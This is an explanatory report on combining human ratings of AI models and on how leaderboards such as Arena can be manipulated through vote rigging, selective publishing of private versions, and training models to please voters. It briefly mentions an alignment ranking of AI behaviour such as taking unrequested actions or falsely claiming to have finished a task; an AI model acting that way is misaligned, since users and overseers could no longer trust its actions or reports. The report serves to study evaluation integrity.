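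### Reweighting votes to match the users

When groups of raters have different preferences and one group is overrepresented on the panel, the evaluator can reweight the votes to match the intended users, as the HUMAINE study did with census data.

The mix of prompts may need the same correction. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the battles that began with a greeting, although the two replies often hardly differed. Another 205 prompts were versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry".

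Suppose that model X beats model Y in 58% of programming battles and 47% of all others. With Arena's mix of prompts, X wins 50.3% of battles overall. At a company where only one prompt in ten is about programming, X would win 48.1%, so Y is the better choice. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users set the weight of each type of prompt. Even with reweighting, a large group can outvote a small one, however strongly the small group objects.

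### Requiring agreement from opposed groups

Some rules give an item a high score only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. The largest example is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. In an early version, when X was still Twitter and the system was called Birdwatch, 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful".

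That threshold fails if most raters share a political leaning. Suppose 95 raters lean one way and five lean the other. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second approve of a partisan note, it gets 86% approval and passes, while a note that 70% of each group approves of does not pass.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

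predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is rater u's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these positions from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If the rater and note are on the same side, the last term is positive and explains part of the approval. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. In the example, the partisan note's score would reflect the 50% midpoint between 90% and 10%, so the other note would win with 70%.

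According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. The fitting process penalizes large values of i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. This makes it hard for a note to get a high i_n with support from only one side.

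Wojcik and colleagues tested the rule in a survey experiment and found that it selected better notes than the simpler rules they tested. On Twitter, people who saw the selected notes were significantly less likely to share the posts. All eight researchers worked for Twitter, but the company has since published the algorithm and its data, so outsiders can check how the rule behaves.

The main drawback is that accurate notes stay hidden when one side rejects them. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never gained enough agreement for publication. The rule also accounts for only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X keeps the viewpoint scale one-dimensional to avoid fitting noise. People who rate AI answers may split by age on some questions and by language on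 others, and a single scale can't represent both divisions well.

When an evaluator already knows the groups, a simpler rule is to rank each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used both approaches to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support. The simpler rule needs large groups, because noise pulls the lowest rate down. If ten groups of 50 raters all have a true approval rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate averages about 49%.

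Rules that require agreement across groups are a poor defense against partisans. If the evaluator counted the seventh rater in the example as a separate group, A's lowest group average would be 2 and B's would be 6.3, so B would win. Requiring agreement gives every recognized group a veto. This makes sense when groups have legitimate differences in values, but it can do serious harm if an interested party qualifies as a group.

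### Maximal lotteries

Majority votes can also contradict each other. In the 2001 skating data, five of the nine judges placed Honda above Weiss, six placed Weiss above Tamura, and five placed Tamura above Honda. Any ranking of the three goes against at least one majority. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a cycle either, because it gives each competitor a single number.

A maximal lottery instead gives each competitor a probability, set so that a competitor drawn at random would, on average, do at least as well as any opponent in head-to-head votes. For the three skaters, the probabilities are 60% for Honda, 20% for Weiss and 20% for Tamura. Against Weiss, for example, Honda leads by one vote and Tamura trails by three, but Honda is three times as likely to be drawn, so the two cancel out. If one competitor beats all the others, as A does in the example with seven raters, that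 competitor gets 100%.

Khalaf and colleagues see another advantage of maximal lotteries for AI leaderboards: a developer can't push a rival down by adding exact copies of a model. An exact copy only takes a share of the original's probability, whereas adding a near copy to a Bradley-Terry ranking can change other models' positions.

However, small changes in the mix of voters can sharply change a maximal lottery. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which protect the group that the chosen models serve worst. The evaluator decides how far the mix of groups might differ from the mix in the data, and the method finds the probabilities of choosing each model that give the highest guaranteed win rate across all those mixes.

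One test of robust lotteries used 37,109 Arena votes from 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English (71% of the votes), Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served. The pattern was the same for 15 models in the HUMAINE data, with raters grouped by ethnicity.

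Some of the differences between languages may be noise. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, the most divided pair, there were 54 English votes but only 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and five in Chinese. If 60% of Chinese-speaking voters really preferred one of the two, a sample of five would still show a majority for the other about a third of the time. Robust lotteries may therefore have helped partly by keeping the method from fitting this noise. The gap between a lottery's win rate on the votes used to calculate it and its win rate on new votes fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.

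Robust lotteries have the same weakness as other rules that protect every group. If the seventh rater counted as a separate group, the most cautious version would give A and B each a 50% chance. Before applying the rule, an evaluator should define the groups by traits that matter to the product, such as language or age, and exclude people with a stake in the result.

### Matching the rule to the problem

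An evaluator who faces several of these problems can combine rules, for example by taking the median within each group of users and then weighting the groups by size.

| Problem | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters with random errors | Mean | One extreme rater can reverse a close result |
| One or two extreme raters | Trimmed mean | Fails if partisans outnumber the dropped scores |
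| Careless or exaggerated scores | Median | Less precise, and ignores a lone correct warning |
| Ranking outputs by grade | Majority judgment | Can contradict what most raters prefer |
| Unequal accuracy, no known answers | Dawid-Skene | Reinforces mistakes that most raters share |
| Unequal accuracy, some known answers | Cooke's method or test-based weights | Needs a long, realistic test |
| Raters or prompts unlike the real users or uses | Reweighting | Large groups still outvote small ones |
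| One side outvoting another | Agreement across groups | Gives each group a veto, even over accurate statements |
| Majorities that contradict each other | Maximal lottery | Sensitive to the mix of voters |
| A group that the overall winner serves badly | Robust lottery | Protects partisans if they count as a group |

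## How easily can a ranking based on human votes be captured?

A good rule for combining ratings limits what one partisan's scores can do, but an interested party can also act before anyone combines the scores. Public leaderboards such as Arena are open to four kinds of influence:

- Dishonest voters back a chosen model whatever it answers.
- Careless voters click without reading, which adds noise but favors no one in particular.
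- Developers and organizers decide which models people see and which results they publish.
- Developers can train a model to give the kind of answer that voters reward, whether or not it is a better answer.

### Dishonest and careless votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. Random votes shrink the gaps between models but should leave their order roughly unchanged, so these moves were probably chance reshuffling among models with similar scores.

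When the 10% of votes all favored the model being tested, all three models rose, Llama-2-7B to 17th place, Mistral-7B to 29th and Llama-2-13B to 28th. Dishonest votes distort a ranking more than random ones. Suppose a model wins 40% of honest votes. If a tenth of its votes are random, its win rate rises to 41%, worth about 7 rating points. If a tenth are dishonest votes in its favor, the rate rises to 46%, worth about 43 points.

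Dishonest votes can more easily make up a tenth of a model's total when the model is new and has few votes. An attacker would need about 330 dishonest votes with a model that has 3,000 honest ones, and almost 6,900 with a model that has 62,000.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated more efficient manipulation in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes. A few hundred rigged votes, less than 0.06% of the record, were enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation that added as many as 27,000 votes, a model gained one place under normal voting and 15 under rigged voting. The simplest kind of rigging needs more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place, and daily voting limits could largely prevent it.

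Min and colleagues ran these tests on a copy of the data, not on the live site, where a real attempt would also have to get past Arena's checks. The simulations therefore show how sensitive the ranking is but don't measure how often anyone has rigged it.

### Why a huge panel can be fragile

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

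| Ranking | Who judged | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In those two votes, the version that moved ahead had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

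The Bradley-Terry model explains why two votes can be enough. If the other ratings stay fixed, removing one loss raises a model's rating by about

174 × P / I

P is the chance the formula gave the model of winning that battle, and I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all its battles. The 174 converts the result into rating points. With 10,000 battles and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, I is 2,000. Removing one loss in a battle the model had a 90% chance of winning adds 0.08 points to its rating, and removing two such losses adds 0.16. The 95% margin of error for the same rating is about 7.6 points, so if removing two votes makes two models swap places, they were effectively tied.

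A larger panel doesn't change the share of votes that must be removed to reverse a lead. For a 10-point lead, that share is about 1.3%, or 130 such losses in 10,000 battles and 1,300 in 100,000. More votes make it clearer whether the lead is real, but the share rises only if the lead is larger. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes in total, yet the top two text models were only seven points apart in mid-November.

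The test is deliberately harsh because it removes the votes that matter most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Comparing models by margins of error instead of exact scores solves part of the problem, but Huang and colleagues still found rankings in which removing a few votes ended a model's sole lead on that basis.

MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change than Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of MT-bench's expert raters and partly because of its prompts. Its designers wrote 80 questions to separate models on skills such as math, reasoning and writing, while Arena's visitors ask whatever they like. The raters' expertise seems to have been the smaller factor, because when AI did the judging, changing the leader still took 1.67% of the votes on MT-bench, compared with 0.018% on Chatbot Arena. MT-bench also compared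 only six models, so it had fewer near-ties.

### Choosing which results to publish

Even without bad votes, a developer can gain from luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some developers could do this privately. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private models between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none.

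Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good and each gets 2,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about 8 points, and the highest-rated version will on average score two standard errors, or 16 points, too high. In mid-November 2026, 45 points separated first place from 29th, so an extra 16 points could move a version up about ten places.

Singh and colleagues estimated gains of 50 to 100 points from simulations. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is reasonable if the versions are equally good. If they differ, the developer also learns which version voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because, it argues, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But that model may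 only be the best at pleasing Arena's visitors, and a competitor who tests one version doesn't get the same chance to choose.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose to publish the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

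The advantage shrinks as new votes come in. If the final score combines 2,000 test votes with 2,000 later ones, a 16-point gain falls to 8 points, and with 18,000 later votes it falls to 1.6. Leaving out the test votes would remove the gain immediately. Singh and colleagues instead recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Singh and colleagues also criticized Arena for showing some models more often than others. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. More battles give a developer more prompts to learn from. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without notice, although it listed only 47 as retired.

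Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree less about the share of open models than it first appears. Arena rejected the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave 40.9% for all open models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%). Together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

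Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

### The Llama 4 case and Arena's new rules

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in April 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a developer that tested 27 private versions and then published one that ranked second. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model that Meta had published for download was a different version, which the organizers then added to the leaderboard. They also released more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles.

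The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's 2025 policy let any developer test several versions of a model, and the site began marking retired models that June. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Under the policy as last updated in April (Arena, 2026), developers must confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

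The confirmation rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. It does less to stop a developer from choosing the luckiest of several versions, since that version can still be the one confirmed. Willison made a similar criticism of Arena's first response to the audit. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, but keeping the other scores private lets a developer choose the highest-scoring version without revealing how many it tried.

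### Training a model to please voters

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, gives an extreme example from the customized Llama 4. When asked what time it was, the model wrote a long reply with bullet points, bold text and emojis that did not answer the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That would make voters no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 check, where visitors and graduate students agreed 73% to 83% of the time. More disagreement is plausible because newer models are closer in quality, but Surge AI also profits if customers distrust unpaid voters.

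Singh and colleagues tested whether a developer can train a model for this kind of contest. As they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, picks the winners on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help a model win more often with an AI judge on Arena prompts, but not how many human votes it would gain.

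The best evidence on what human voters reward comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from the arena. Like Arena's style correction, its version of the Bradley-Terry model separates the effect of presentation from each model's general strength. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

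| Feature | Odds of winning | An even contest becomes | Equivalent rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% | 18 points |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% | 14 points |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% | 27 points |

These effects on a single vote are small, but they change a close ranking substantially. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July, turning on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

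Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability tests that don't use arena votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw ranking did. Its correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. Adjusting for language as well lowered the correlation to 0.64. The differences for formatting were small enough to be chance, so adjusting for it may not make the ranking better or worse.

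Good presentation can be part of a good answer. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the main point. If stronger models also format more carefully, adjusting for formatting removes some of their real advantage. The association with bold text fell from 15.8% in single exchanges to 3.1% in longer conversations. People who continue a conversation may pay more attention to content, but they choose whether to continue, so they may differ from other voters in other ways. To settle the question, researchers would have to show people the same content with different formatting.

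Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for Compar:IA, recommend publishing both rankings. This would at least show which positions depend on presentation. However, developers who deliberately optimize for votes can turn to features that the adjustment doesn't cover. Compar:IA's live adjustment, for example, leaves out vocabulary, which was more strongly associated with votes than bold text or length.

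### Can Arena be neutral about its customers?

Arena earns money partly from the developers it ranks, and its annualized revenue more than tripled to $100 million between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Constantin. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation, after raising $150 million in January at $1.7 billion. The research firm Sacra infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early revenue came from a few big customers, mainly AI labs and large companies. Customers pay for what they use, so a lab that disliked its ranking could quickly spend less.

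In its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models recognize them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to evaluate them. Arena also has a business reason to be fair, because customers have little use for a ranking that nobody believes. Its testing policy is public, and Arena says any developer can submit as many versions as Arena has capacity for.

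Critics reply that equal rules can still favor the companies with the most models to submit. Those companies get more attempts and more data, and they are also the most likely customers. Any such advantage matters more since October, when Arena added an alignment ranking, which covers behavior such as taking actions the user didn't request or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

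*The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether paying Arena gives developers an advantage, because its data end in April 2025 and Arena launched its first paid product that September. Large developers therefore had their advantages before they could buy anything from Arena. If Arena published which ranked developers were customers and when they began to pay, outsiders could check whether those developers' models then appeared more often or rose in the rankings.

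### Experts chosen by the developer

Asplund notes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that Arena's visitors vote without pay, whereas companies such as Scale and Mercor pay contractors and people with PhDs to grade AI output. Strangers have almost no way to add votes to a paid expert panel, but the developer that commissions it may choose the raters, the prompts and which results others see.

A developer can capture a ranking just by choosing the raters, even if all of them are honest. Suppose that 20 experts differ in how much they like the developer's style, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, as in the earlier pilot example. If the developer knows their tastes from previous work and hires the five most favorable, the panel will on average favor its model by 0.27 points more than all 20 would. That is more than the 0.2-point difference the pilot was designed to detect. As with other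 captured panels, measuring reliability would not reveal the problem.

Developers can publish panel studies selectively, just as they can leaderboard scores. If two models are equally good, one study has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant advantage for the developer's model by luck. If the developer runs five studies and publishes the best, the chance is 12%. Outsiders could detect private model versions on Arena by sampling its public battles, but they have no similar way to count a developer's unpublished studies.

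MT-bench's steadiness in Huang's test doesn't rule out that someone chose the raters or questions to favor a particular model, because the test only measures how many votes a result depends on. In skating, national federations tended to select the judges most biased in their favor, so a developer that wants others to trust its panel could let an independent body choose the experts.

### How well do the defenses work?

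Checks for automated voting stop crude attempts but miss some others. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 votes to Arena, despite its two bot-detection services. They voted "tie" every time to avoid helping any model. Arena may have improved its checks since then. Requiring verified accounts would make bulk voting harder but could also drive away honest visitors. None of these studies measured either effect.

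Dishonest voters are hard to identify by looking for unusual votes, because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Removing voters who disagree with the majority would therefore remove many honest ones.

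When cheating is rare, even a good detector flags mostly honest voters. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 voters are dishonest, and a check catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest voters. It will flag about 59 people, of whom about 50 are honest. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each person ranks the models across many votes, since people agree more about models overall than about single answers. This requires a long voting record for each person, which casual visitors don't have.

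Random pairing and hidden names protect a ranking against voters who favor a model out of loyalty. They protect less well against a developer that can recognize its own model's answers. For each of three models, Zhao and colleagues recognized 91% to 100% of its answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other answers to it. Neither measure prevents voters from rewarding style. On Compar:IA, where some users choose which models to compare, the association between formatting and votes was about the same when the analysis included only random pairs.

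Publishing the votes has the best record as a defense, because most of these findings depended on published votes. Huang and colleagues could identify the two decisive votes, and anyone could inspect the Llama 4 battles. But published data also help developers train for the leaderboard, and they often don't show who voted. Compar:IA's release has no user identifiers, so researchers can't check whether a few people cast many of the votes. Giving each voter a permanent random code would let researchers check this, but it would somewhat reduce privacy.

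Independent recruitment protects against strangers flooding the vote, and a planned sample like HUMAINE's also prevents one group from dominating by turning up in larger numbers. None of the studies reviewed here tested how well a recruited panel resists deliberate manipulation. The recruiter also can't stop a sponsor from commissioning several panels and publishing only the most flattering result. To rule that out, the sponsor would have to register each study before the first rating and commit to publishing it whatever the result.
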